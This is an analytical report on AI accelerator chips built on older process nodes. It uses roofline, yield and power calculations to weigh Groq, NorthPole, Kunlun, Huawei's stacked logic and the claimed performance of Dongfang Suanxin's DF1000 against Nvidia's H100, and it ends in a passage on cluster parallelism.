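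Groq, an American start-up, built such a chip at 14nm. *Think Fast* (Abts et al., 2020) describes a 725-square-millimetre die with 220 megabytes of SRAM and no external DRAM for the model. The chip also omits much of the control circuitry of a normal processor. A GPU selects each instruction while it is running, and keeps other work ready in case data arrives late. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, plans everything in advance, down to the clock cycle in which each number reaches each circuit, so the hardware doesn't have to handle data arriving unexpectedly.

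This leaves space for 409,600 8-bit multiply-add circuits. At the usual clock of 0.9 GHz they reach

$$2 \times 409{,}600 \times 0.9 \text{ GHz} \approx 737 \text{ TOPS}$$

or 37% of an H100-equivalent. Groq originally announced the design as capable of 1,000 TOPS, which would take a clock of about 1.2 GHz. In FP16 the rate is only a quarter as high, about 184 TFLOPS. That is reasonably close to the 218 TFLOPS from the scaling exercise, and the much better 8-bit result shows what a designer can gain by specialising. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the chip processed 20,400 images a second, one at a time. GPUs usually have to collect images into large batches to reach their best rates.

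The drawback is that each chip has little memory. At 8 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would fill the SRAM of 318 Groq chips, leaving no space for conversations. Groq's public demonstration reportedly used 576 chips. It answered each user at around 300 tokens a second, far above the 48 that a single H100's memory bandwidth allows, but the 576 dies contain as much silicon as 510 H100s. Many users can share such a system, so it makes sense if enough of them will pay for speed. It is much less useful to a company that wants to run many different large models or change them often.

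IBM's NorthPole, a research chip made at 12nm, takes the idea of local memory further. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha et al., *Science*, 2023) describes its 256 small cores, each with its own memory next to its arithmetic circuits. The chip has 224 megabytes of memory in total on 800 square millimetres. At 0.4 GHz, its peak 8-bit rate is only about 210 TOPS. But on ResNet-50 it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12nm process, and its latency was 22 times lower.

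The comparison holds the node roughly constant, so it is good evidence that layout matters. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and fits easily on the chip. *Breakthrough Low-Latency, High-Energy-Efficiency LLM Inference Performance Using NorthPole* (Appuswamy et al., 2024) reports a test of a language model with 3 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each and divided among 16 chips. Each user received a new token in less than a millisecond. The system produced 28,356 tokens a second in total, and its cards used 672 watts, less than one H100 uses.

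The best-known number from that test is a 73-fold advantage in energy efficiency over a GPU made with a newer process, when the GPU runs at its shortest delay. A GPU has to serve very few users at a time to respond that fast, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Serving more users per GPU would shrink the gap but make each user wait longer.

Larger models again require more hardware. *A Scalable NorthPole System* (2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole chips that ran three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and drew 30 kilowatts, as much as 43 H100s. A single H100 could hold all three copies in a third of its memory, but it would answer much more slowly. To get the speed of nearby memory with fewer chips, designers can stack DRAM on the processor, as Dongfang Suanxin does.

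### A conventional 14nm accelerator

Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave its first Kunlun accelerator a more conventional design, with a processor and HBM in one package, and Samsung made it at 14nm. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor with Samsung I-Cube 2.5D Package Technology Advanced Packaging* lists a peak of 260 TOPS and 16 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 512 gigabytes a second. It also calls Kunlun China's first domestically produced AI accelerator, which can only refer to the design, since Samsung made both the die and the package.

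The two companies rated Kunlun at 150 watts when they announced it in 2019. That makes 1.7 TOPS per watt, compared with 2.8 for the H100's dense 8-bit rate. On paper, then, a 14nm chip for 8-bit inference can use about 1.6 times the H100's energy per operation, while the V100 uses 3.4 times as much as the H100 in FP16. Kunlun's rating is "up to 260 TOPS", and the chip may not reach that peak at 150 watts. Still, the comparison suggests that 2,400 watts is a pessimistic estimate for inference chips, since eight Kunlun chips would match the H100's 8-bit rate with 1,200 watts.

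The chips described so far give a fairly consistent picture:

| Chip | Highest dense rate | H100-equivalents | Memory in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (12nm) | 210 TOPS, 8-bit | 0.11 | 0.22 GB |
| V100 (12nm) | 125 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 0.13 | 16 GB |
| Kunlun 1 (14nm) | 260 TOPS, 8-bit | 0.13 | 16 GB |
| H100 design at 12nm (estimate) | 218 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 0.22 | depends on the package |
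| Groq (14nm) | 737 TOPS, 8-bit | 0.37 | 0.22 GB |
| H100 (4nm-class) | 989 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 1 | 80 GB |

One large 14nm die should thus reach between a tenth and two fifths of an H100-equivalent. Only a chip that does mostly 8-bit inference would reach the upper part of that range. If a company claims much more than 1,000 TOPS for a 14nm product, the figure most likely includes several dies, counts 4-bit operations or assumes sparsity. Any of these can be legitimate, but the figure is then not directly comparable to the dense 8-bit throughput of a single die.

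Both companies that sold 14nm accelerators, Baidu and Groq, left the node as soon as they could. Baidu moved to 7nm for its second Kunlun in 2021 and, as TechInsights notes, mounted a single die on a circuit board without the expensive package. Groq chose Samsung's 4nm process for its next chip, and at the end of 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. NorthPole has stayed a research project. Firms with access to newer factories can combine clever design with a better process, but those without it have to rely more on extra silicon.

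### Putting more silicon in the package

The most direct way to add silicon is to place several dies in one package, where they can exchange data much faster than chips on separate boards. At an estimated four and a half dies per H100, this seems quite manageable.

But the package also has to hold the memory. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have an area of about 5.5 full-size dies. Using 4.5 logic dies would leave little room for memory, and the slower, more efficient arrangement with 5.7 dies wouldn't fit at all. A 14nm design would have to use several packages, deliver less performance, or stack its memory above or below the logic.

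Manufacturing losses also grow with the amount of silicon. One flaw can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often, and a fault in assembly can waste every good die in the package. Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, which SMIC makes with a 7nm process rather than a 14nm one, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to get more working dies from SMIC. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple performance per chip by late 2028. The process it expects to use then is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them.

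Nvidia also combines several dies in one package, and its dies are made on more advanced processes. A Chinese designer who fits five 14nm dies in a package can match the H100's arithmetic throughput, but the H100 has only one die. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two dies of the largest printable size, and TSMC plans packages with room for 14 by 2028.

### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's most ambitious plan is to build chips vertically. He Tingbo, who runs the company's semiconductor division, presented it at a symposium on 25 May 2026. According to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026), the aim is to shorten the time signals take to travel instead of shrinking the transistors. Some coverage has confused 1.4nm, the class of process Huawei wants to match, with 14nm. The plan uses transistors of the 5nm to 7nm class.

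The technique, LogicFolding, splits a block of circuits that would normally sit on one die between two stacked dies. The manufacturer joins the dies by hybrid bonding, which makes the connections dense enough for the two halves to work as one circuit. A signal that would have crossed the block on a long wire can instead take a short vertical connection. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that keep a signal strong, so the design saves space and power. Shortening the slowest signal path can also allow a higher clock speed, because that path limits the speed of the whole chip.

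Huawei is starting with the Kirin processor in its 2026 phones. The chip folds only part of the die. The company reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than the year before, and a 13% higher peak clock. Epoch AI also gives a 41% reduction in power, but an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page gives 41% higher power efficiency, which would be a reduction of only about 29%. These are Huawei's own figures for a phone chip, and industry insiders cited in the digest caution that they aren't directly comparable with progress in process nodes.

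The main reason for caution is that Huawei adds up the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. Two layers still use two pieces of silicon, so folding doesn't reduce the number of wafers a factory must process for a given number of transistors. Its benefits are shorter wires and a smaller footprint.

The V100, a 12nm chip, has about 26 million transistors per square millimetre, and the H100 has about 98 million. Matching the H100's density would take four stacked layers of 12nm logic. With each layer running at the V100's normal power, the stack would give off 1.5 watts per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 0.86 for the H100, and heat from the inner layers would have to escape through the outer ones. Two layers are more realistic. They would give off 0.74 watts per square millimetre, slightly less than the H100, and reach about half its density.

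Large dies are also much harder to stack than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) are free of defects, but at the same defect density only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be. If the manufacturer bonds dies without first removing the bad ones, about half of the small stacks work but only about 1% of the large ones, even with no bonding errors. These percentages don't apply directly to 14nm, which is a more mature process and should have fewer defects. A sensible designer would in any case stack several smaller dies.

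Huawei doesn't expect to use LogicFolding in an AI accelerator until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Its density target for phone chips rises slowly to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031, when it is supposed to match the density of a 1.4nm process. Epoch AI estimates that two complete layers of today's logic could hold at most about 310 million. Reaching 400 million would therefore require a third layer, denser circuits or both, and Huawei hasn't explained which. Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to use more power and cost more to make than a flat 1.4nm chip of equal density.

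TSMC should have its own 1.4nm process in production two or three years before Huawei's target date. Nvidia also reportedly plans to use stacked logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, with a 1.6nm-class process. Two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as the unstacked Ascend that Huawei plans for the same year.

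## Checking whether memory can keep the processor busy

A chip reaches its peak arithmetic rate only while its memory supplies numbers as fast as the circuits use them. During language model decoding, the memory usually can't keep up. Dongfang Suanxin's case for the DF1000 is based on this: if a processor spends most of its time waiting for data, a company with slower logic can catch up by using faster memory. How much this helps depends on the task, and a short formula gives a good estimate.

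### The roofline formula

Williams, Waterman and Patterson published the formula in *Roofline* (2009):

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(\text{peak arithmetic rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

The last term is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The attainable rate rises with the operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. It reaches the peak when the operations per byte equal the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. For an H100 in BF16, that is 989 TFLOPS divided by 3.35 terabytes a second, or about 295 operations per byte. Any program below 295, however well written, leaves part of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle.

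During decode, each user's next token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and a BF16 parameter takes up two bytes. Decode for one user therefore sits at one operation per byte on this graph, which limits the H100 to 3.35 TFLOPS, a third of a percent of its peak. Each additional user adds one operation per byte, so about 295 users would have to share the chip to keep it busy. Moving everything to 8 bits doubles both the operations per byte and the peak rate, so the number of users stays the same.

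In prefill, a single 2,000-token prompt gives about 2,000 operations per byte, far beyond the corner. Training processes even more tokens at a time.

Long conversations complicate the decode calculation, because users share the model's parameters but each needs separate working memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which also features in the DF1000's publicity, needs about 0.33 megabytes for every token of a conversation at 16 bits, or 2.6 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens. Each further user adds about 161 billion operations and 2.6 gigabytes of reading per generated token, which is 61 operations per byte. The overall ratio can't exceed 61 however many users share the chip, so the H100 can't get past about a fifth of its peak. Shortening the conversations to 2,000 tokens raises the limit to about 220 operations per byte, because the chip has less memory to read for each user.

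### Bonding memory to logic

The H100 reads its five HBM stacks through 5,120 data wires, each carrying a little over 5 billion bits a second. A designer can increase bandwidth by speeding up the wires or adding more. Both are difficult with HBM, because faster signals take more power and all the wires have to leave the logic die along its edges. If the memory sits on top of the logic instead, the connections can use the whole surface of the die.

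Hybrid bonding makes those connections very small. Dongfang Suanxin stacks whole wafers before cutting them into chips, according to Sina's *东方算芯发布软件定义近存计算3D AI芯片DF1000* (2026). The general process works like this:

1. One factory makes the logic wafer and another makes the DRAM wafer, each with the process that suits it.
2. The manufacturer covers both wafers with glass-like silicon oxide, sets small copper pads into it, and polishes the surfaces until they are flat to within a few nanometres. The copper ends up very slightly below the oxide.
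3. A machine aligns the wafers face to face and presses them together. The oxide surfaces stick at room temperature.
4. Heating to a few hundred degrees makes the copper expand more than the oxide, so that opposite pads meet and fuse.
5. The manufacturer grinds one wafer down from the back and adds vertical connections through the remaining silicon, for power, outside signals and any further layers.

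Older stacking methods join dies with solder bumps that are tens of micrometres apart. According to Sina's *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026), a favourable trade-press profile, the DF1000's contacts are less than a micrometre apart. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of contacts that fit in a given area. A square millimetre has room for 625 contacts at a spacing of 40 micrometres, about 111,000 at 3 micrometres, and a million at 1 micrometre.

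With so many contacts, each can run slowly. The DF1000's claimed 6.4 terabytes a second is 51 trillion bits a second. At 500 million bits a second each, that takes about 100,000 data contacts, which fit into one square millimetre at a spacing of 3 micrometres, so the contacts clearly don't limit the bandwidth. To deliver so much data at once, the DRAM has to be divided into many small blocks that work in parallel, each with its own control circuits. The company's own claims are much more modest than the contact density would suggest. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists them as ten times as many vertical connections through the silicon and five times the bandwidth at the same capacity.

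Hybrid bonding also saves energy. A wire a few micrometres long has far less capacitance than one that crosses an interposer, so each bit takes less charge to send. Slow signals also don't need the high-power circuits that drive fast ones. A common estimate for HBM2, an older generation of HBM, is about 4 picojoules per bit. At that rate, moving 6.4 terabytes a second would take about 200 watts.

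### Two earlier chips

Dongfang Suanxin calls the DF1000 the world's first software-defined near-memory 3D chip. The chip is first only if "software-defined" is part of the description, because other Chinese designers had already combined DRAM and logic in this way.

*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (Tam et al., 2020) describes Sunrise, an accelerator with stacked memory and 40nm logic. Its designers reported the same energy efficiency as competing 7nm chips. They also projected that a version on a newer process would be seven times as fast as the best chips of the time and more than ten times as efficient. The first result is more useful for judging older nodes because it comes from a chip that was built. But Sunrise was a small chip, and equal efficiency doesn't show how much silicon is needed to reach a given speed.

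Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, presented a larger example at the 2022 ISSCC, a leading chip design conference. *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm² 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding with Process-Near-Memory Engine for Recommendation System* (Niu et al.) describes a chip with 55nm logic bonded to 25nm DRAM. Moving a bit between them took 0.88 picojoules. At the DF1000's bandwidth, that would come to about 45 watts instead of 200, if the two estimates count the same circuits. The chip reached a bandwidth of about 1.4 terabytes a second on roughly 600 square millimetres, or 2.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

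That density makes the DF1000's bandwidth believable. With memory like DAMO's, the DF1000 would need about 2,800 square millimetres of silicon to reach 6.4 terabytes a second. It probably either has about that much or can make up the difference with newer DRAM.

But the DAMO chip's task was close to ideal for near-memory computing. A recommendation system looks up entries for a user and thousands of products in very large tables and does little arithmetic with each. It needs so few operations per byte that even 55nm logic can keep up with the memory. Decode for a few users also needs few operations per byte, unlike prefill and training.

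### What stacking costs

Heat is the most obvious difficulty with bonded memory. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge, which leaks away faster as the cell warms up. Ordinary DRAM rewrites every cell about every 64 milliseconds, and twice as often above 85°C. Bonded memory lies directly against the processor, rather than beside it like HBM, so one of the two has to shed its heat through the other.

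*Tasa* (2025), a design study of stacked memory for language models, found that chips with stacked memory get hotter than flat ones and have larger temperature differences across the die. It proposes mixing two kinds of processor core, fast ones for arithmetic-heavy steps and energy-efficient ones for steps that mostly read memory. In simulations, this lowered the peak temperature by 5 to 9 degrees, and the design ran models of about 65 billion parameters more than twice as fast as the GPUs in the comparison. A real chip would also have to survive years of heating and cooling.

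A 14nm design spreads the same arithmetic over more silicon than a newer design does, which raises the cost but keeps the memory cooler. At full power, the V100, which is made on an older node than the H100, gives off less than half as much heat per square millimetre.

Alignment and cleanliness are harder to judge from a specification sheet. When contacts are 1 micrometre apart, the machine has to align two 300-millimetre wafers to within a fraction of a micrometre across their whole surface. A speck of dust keeps the wafers apart over an area much wider than the speck itself, and can ruin every contact in that area.

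Bonding whole wafers also compounds manufacturing losses, as it does with stacked logic, because the manufacturer can't remove the bad dies first. For $n$ layers of memory the yield is roughly

$$Y = Y_{\text{logic}} \times (Y_{\text{DRAM}} \times Y_{\text{bond}})^n$$

If 80% of the logic dies, 90% of the DRAM dies and 95% of the bonds work, then 68% of stacks with one layer of memory are good, but only 43% of stacks with four layers are. Spare memory rows and processor cores can make some of the defective stacks usable. Wei Shaojun, who founded and runs Dongfang Suanxin, said that stacking often lowers yields and called the lack of advanced nodes the industry's ultimate performance ceiling, according to TrendForce.

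For large language models, the main drawback of bonded memory is its limited capacity. Unlike HBM, it can't extend beyond the logic below it. DAMO's chip stored 64 megabits, or 8 megabytes, per square millimetre. A layer of that memory over a die the size of a V100 would hold 6.5 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. Newer DRAM would hold more, and so would extra layers, though adding layers would lower yield and increase heat.

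*Stratum* (2025) proposes easing the memory bottleneck with DRAM whose many layers are built up on a single wafer instead of bonded one by one. This memory sits on its own logic die next to a GPU, which still does the heavy arithmetic. The study estimates up to 8.3 times the decode throughput and up to 7.7 times the energy efficiency of GPUs alone. But the design depends on a kind of memory that no manufacturer sells in quantity, and it keeps the advanced processor that an older-node design is meant to replace.

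### Wei's claim of 120 TFLOPS

In November 2025, eight months before the DF1000's launch, Wei claimed that a Chinese chip with 14nm logic and 18nm DRAM could compete with Nvidia's 4nm products. He gave its speed as 120 TFLOPS and its efficiency as 2 TFLOPS per watt, which implies a power draw of 60 watts.

The speed is easy to believe, since a V100, with its single die, is slightly faster. It is only an eighth of the H100's speed.

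The bolder half of the claim is the efficiency, which on paper is 1.4 times the H100's and nearly five times the V100's. Stacked memory can explain only a small part of this advantage. The V100 moves up to 900 gigabytes a second to and from its HBM2, which takes about 29 watts at 4 picojoules per bit. If that traffic used no power, the chip's 300 watts would fall by about a tenth.

The rest has to come from the processor. Lowering the clock and voltage helps, but Nvidia's figures for running a V100 slowly imply a gain of only about 1.5 times. Leaving out the circuits that make a GPU versatile also helps. The number format could explain much more. Baidu's 14nm Kunlun reached 1.7 TOPS per watt in 8-bit arithmetic, so 2 TFLOPS per watt would be unremarkable at 8 bits and very good at 16. Excluding voltage conversion and links from the power figure would also raise the result.

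If the figures hold for 16-bit arithmetic and a complete chip, eight of these chips would match an H100 on paper while using about 500 watts, compared with the H100's 700. That would be a real achievement in efficiency, but replacing one Nvidia chip would still take eight large dies, eight sets of bonded memory and a network.

### The DF1000's figures

The DF1000 is a much larger product than the one Wei described. Dongfang Suanxin, founded in May 2024, builds on research into reconfigurable chips that Wei's group at Tsinghua University began in 2006. Its investors, which include China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, valued it at 12.3 billion yuan in April 2026, according to TrendForce.

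| | DF1000, claimed | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 rate, TFLOPS | 520 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 6.4 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Corner of the roofline, operations per byte | 81 | 295 | 206 |
| Links to other chips, GB/s | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory capacity, GB | not stated | 80 | 141 |
| Maximum power, watts | not stated | 700 | 700 |

The DF1000's 520 TFLOPS is 53% of the H100's arithmetic rate, but none of the launch reports specifies whether that figure is dense. If it assumes sparsity, the chip has about a quarter of the H100's rate. Its memory bandwidth is 1.9 times the H100's and a third higher than the H200's, while its links only match the H100's. Sina's trade profile describes its performance as several times that of traditional HBM solutions, which is wrong for Nvidia's current products and even for the H200.

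Taking the figures as dense, the roofline formula gives these upper limits in BF16:

| Operations per byte | Typical work | DF1000, TFLOPS | H100, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | decode for one user | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 40 | decode for 40 users, short conversations | 256 | 134 |
| 81 | decode for 81 users, short conversations | 520 | 271 |
| 155 | decode for 155 users, short conversations | 520 | 520 |
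| 2,000 | prefill of a 2,000-token prompt | 520 | 989 |

The DF1000 is 1.9 times as fast as the H100 below 81 operations per byte. Its lead shrinks above that, the two chips are equally fast at about 155, and the H100 is 1.9 times as fast above 295. With the 8,000-token conversations described earlier, decode never exceeds 61 operations per byte, so the DF1000 would stay 1.9 times as fast for any number of users, provided its memory could hold all their conversations.

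This balance makes commercial sense. Nvidia's H20, its version for China, has only 148 TFLOPS of compute and 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Its corner is at 37 operations per byte, even lower than the DF1000's, and Chinese companies wanted it for inference. The DF1000 would beat it on both compute and bandwidth.

Dongfang Suanxin nevertheless presents the DF1000 as a training chip, as Wei said in July 2026 in United Daily News's *陸自研大模型訓練AI晶片* (2026). BF16 is a suitable format for training, and the published figures don't rule it out. But training is mostly large matrix multiplication, where the extra bandwidth helps little and the chip has about half the performance of an H100.

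The company says software-defined hardware gets more out of the same circuits. In such a chip, software can change the connections between arithmetic units to suit each operation. Different parts of a task then run at the same time in different areas of the chip (spatial parallelism), and the same area runs several parts in turn (time-division multiplexing). According to Sina's trade profile, the chip also moves data while it calculates and has no conventional caches, the small memories in which a processor keeps recently used data.

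All of this can raise utilization, the share of the peak that real work uses, but not the peak itself. If an H100 reaches 40% utilization in training, it delivers about 396 TFLOPS, and a DF1000 would need 76% utilization to match it. That may be possible for a well-matched workload, but it is far more than large training runs normally achieve, and the company hasn't published a training result to support it.

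Huawei's Ascend 950DT may be the more relevant rival, since Chinese buyers can get it without a foreign licence. It already runs in a commercial cluster in Shantou, and each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to World Journal's *中國首個Token出海算力集群 汕頭啟用*. That is less than two thirds of the DF1000's bandwidth. If the 950DT's BF16 rate is half its FP8 rate of 1 PFLOPS, the two chips have roughly the same BF16 throughput, so Dongfang Suanxin is claiming that its DF1000 matches a 7nm chip.

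### How much silicon and power it needs

The claim is possible if the DF1000 contains several dies. At the V100's performance per square millimetre, 520 TFLOPS would take about 3,400 square millimetres of logic, a little over four V100-sized dies. Four dies at 130 TFLOPS each would reach 520, and each would be only slightly faster than a V100 or the chip in Wei's earlier claim. A more modern design that used its transistors as efficiently as the H100 could reach the same total with about 1,900 square millimetres. The company hasn't disclosed the number or size of the dies.

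Four large dies are also easier to fit into a package when the memory sits on top of them and not beside them.

Eastmoney's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026) reported that Dongfang Suanxin displayed the slogan "14nm≈4nm" at a stand at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The slogan is wrong by a wide margin about the process itself, since the H100 gets 1.2 TFLOPS from each square millimetre of logic and the DF1000 probably gets between 0.15 and 0.27. It is defensible as a comparison of finished products running decode, because the company can use more silicon in each chip and speed up the memory.

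The DF1000's power draw is easier to bound than to estimate. According to Sina's trade profile, the chip follows OAM 2.0, an open standard for accelerator modules that allows roughly 1,000 watts each. At the V100's efficiency it would need about 1,250 watts, so it must be at least somewhat more efficient than the V100. At the 2 TFLOPS per watt Wei claimed earlier, it would need only 260 watts.

The missing figure for memory capacity is a bigger problem for anyone judging the chip. At the density of DAMO's DRAM, one layer covering 3,400 square millimetres would hold 27 gigabytes, and one covering 1,900 would hold 15. The DF1000 would need three to six such layers to match the H100's 80 gigabytes, or fewer if its DRAM is denser. If it has little memory, an operator could still divide a model among several chips and combine their bandwidth. But the operator would have to buy more chips for each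 model, and there would be less space for the long conversations in which the DF1000 should do best.

### The claim of 500 tokens a second

The most specific performance claim for the DF1000, reported by ServerNews, is up to 500 tokens a second on Llama 3 70B. The figure comes from the company's own laboratory, according to Yeniçağ's *Küresel ambargolara yerli mimariyle yanıt*. Neither report gives the number format, the number of chips or the number of users, all of which affect what the figure means.

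The model's 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes in BF16. If one chip has to read all of them for every token, a single user can get at most

$$\frac{6{,}400 \text{ GB/s}}{140 \text{ GB}} \approx 46 \text{ tokens a second}$$

which is less than a tenth of the claim. Shorter formats and more chips raise the limit:

| Arrangement, one user | DF1000, tokens a second | H100, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
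| One chip, BF16 | 46 | 24 |
| One chip, 8-bit | 91 | 48 |
| One chip, 4-bit | 183 | 96 |
| Eight chips, BF16 | 366 | 191 |
| Eight chips, 8-bit | 731 | 383 |

Some of these arrangements may not fit in memory. The BF16 model is too large for one H100, and the DF1000's capacity is unknown.

An eight-chip server with 8-bit parameters could reach 500 tokens a second for one user by using 68% of its combined bandwidth. That would be a good result, and eight H100s could not match it if they read the parameters once per token. It would also require links that respond quickly. Dividing each layer among the chips takes about 160 exchanges of partial results per token, which at 500 tokens a second leaves only 12.5 microseconds for each exchange and the calculation before it. Because the messages are small, the time they take depends mainly on the links' response time, which can't be inferred from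 a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second.

Another option is speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its parameters only once. If the large model accepts enough drafted tokens to average three tokens per pass, one DF1000 with 4-bit parameters could reach about 550 tokens a second. The method also works on Nvidia's chips, so a fair comparison would use it on both.

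The figure might also be the total for many users. A single DF1000 needs only 11 simultaneous users to reach 500 tokens a second in BF16, and an H100 needs 21, if the model fits. A total of 500 would be rather poor for the DF1000, less than 14% of the roughly 3,700 tokens a second that its compute could support with 81 users and short conversations.

So the same claim fits anything from a very fast server to a slow one. A benchmark that listed the number of chips, users and bits, and the lengths of the prompts and answers, would show which it is.

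Yeniçağ reports a second laboratory figure, a latency of 20 milliseconds on "DeepSeek-3.2", apparently the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model. If this is the time between one user's tokens, each user gets 50 tokens a second. The model has about 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. A server handling many users at once reads nearly all the parameters, because different tokens need different ones. In an 8-bit format, eight DF1000s would take about 13 milliseconds to read them. A latency of 20 milliseconds on a busy eight-chip server is therefore plausible, but only if each chip has at least 84 gigabytes of memory. The same latency would be less impressive on a larger system.

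The company's claims are consistent with the physics of stacked memory, but none of the launch reports cites an independent test of them.

### Who makes it, and whether it has shipped

Every stage from wafer manufacture to packaging and testing takes place in China, according to ifeng's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026), but the report doesn't name a manufacturer. SMIC is an obvious candidate for the logic, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, for the memory, but neither appears in the company's announcements. The company that does the bonding could be the hardest to identify, and its stage could matter most for production volume.

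Reports conflict on whether deliveries have begun. TrendForce reported on 14 July 2026 that the chip was ready for mass production and that shipments should begin by the end of the year. Three days later, Eastmoney carried a report from the company's conference stand that the chip had already entered "mass-production delivery". According to United Daily News, Wei had said earlier that month that deployment would take place in the second half of the year, starting with companies and universities in Shanghai.

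These statements can all be true if the company delivered a few early systems in July and planned larger shipments for later. But none of the reports names a customer that has received chips or gives a quantity, so the start of volume shipments remains unconfirmed. A working chip at a trade fair is good evidence that the design functions, but it provides very little information about yield.

### The planned successors

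Dongfang Suanxin has published targets for two more generations, which ServerNews lists:

| | DF1000 | DF2000, planned | DF3000, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 rate, TFLOPS | 520 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 6.4 | 15 | 20 |
| Corner of the roofline, operations per byte | 81 | 67 | 100 |
| Links to other chips, GB/s | 900 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Sources disagree on the release dates. One of the company's vice-presidents expects the DF2000 in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the DF3000 a year later, according to Sina. ServerNews reports that the DF2000 will arrive closer to 2027 and the DF3000 in 2028. In City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware*, Wei says only that the next generation should tape out, meaning the finished design goes to the factory, by the end of 2026. The first wafers take months to make and are followed by testing and corrections, so if the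 chip launched in the same quarter as its tape-out, customers would not yet be able to use it.

The DF2000 would slightly exceed the H100 and H200 in arithmetic throughput and have three times the H200's memory bandwidth. ServerNews reports that it is also a 14nm design. Even with the H100's efficient use of transistors, 1,000 TFLOPS would take about four and a half maximum-size dies, and at the V100's density it would take eight. The company has announced a packaging method that will combine several logic dies with stacked memory in future products, so it evidently intends to add silicon.

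Adding silicon becomes much harder with the DF3000. On the more favourable estimate, its 2,000 TFLOPS would need nine large 14nm dies, each with bonded memory. That is nearly four times as much silicon as a DF1000 of the same design would use, unless Dongfang Suanxin moves to a newer node or finds a way to fit much more arithmetic into the same area. The company wants the DF3000 to compete with Nvidia's B300, which has only two logic dies and was on sale in 2025.

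## Working out the size, power and cost of a cluster

No company trains a frontier model on a single chip, so a company with weaker chips can try to compensate by using more of them. American companies also add chips every year. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and the rest to longer training runs.

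A cluster of 100,000 H100s is a useful target for a calculation. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips from the H100's generation, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

### The number of chips

At 520 TFLOPS each in BF16, matching the cluster's peak takes

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 989}{520} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ DF1000s}$$

Matching 100,000 H100s would take 4.1 million DeepEyes boxes, at 41 boxes per H100. The boxes would cost about $580 million at the reported launch price, while the H100s would cost at least $2.5 billion. But the boxes' network is far too slow for training, so only the DF1000 is worth considering further.

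Dongfang Suanxin hasn't claimed anything close to this scale. Yeniçağ reports servers with eight DF1000s and "lossless" scaling to between 64 and 512 chips. The server's stated speed of 4.16 PFLOPS is eight times 520 TFLOPS, so it isn't a measurement. A system of 512 chips would have the peak speed of about 270 H100s, and the cluster would need 370 such systems working together.

### What the chips have to send one another

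An operator can divide training among chips in several ways, and each loads a different part of the cluster's network. Llama 3 70B, used here as an example, has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The groups average their corrections to the parameters once per step. If 64 chips share a copy, each chip handles about 2.2 gigabytes of corrections and sends roughly twice that amount, which takes about a tenth of a second over an ordinary data-centre connection of 50 gigabytes a second. A step usually takes seconds, so data parallelism works over fairly slow links.

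Tensor parallelism divides every layer among several chips, which have to combine their partial results four times per layer. In a group of eight chips, each chip sends about 9 megabytes per token of training text. An H100 working at 40% of its peak finishes its share of a token's arithmetic in 0.13 milliseconds, so it needs to send about 70 gigabytes a second. The links inside an H100 server are fast enough, at 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, but a network connection of 50 gigabytes a second would leave the chip idle part of the time. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack.

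Slower chips need less bandwidth because they take longer to do the arithmetic. A DF1000 at the same utilization would need to send only about 36 gigabytes a second.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. The groups pass on little data, but each training step runs forward through all of them and then backward. The last groups therefore wait at the start and end of the step, and the first groups wait in the middle. With $p$ stages, and the text for each step divided into $m$ pieces,

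$$\text{idle share} = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

With eight stages and 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time. If the operator doubles the number of chips by doubling the number of model copies, but keeps the total text per step the same, each copy gets only 16 pieces and the idle share rises to 30%.

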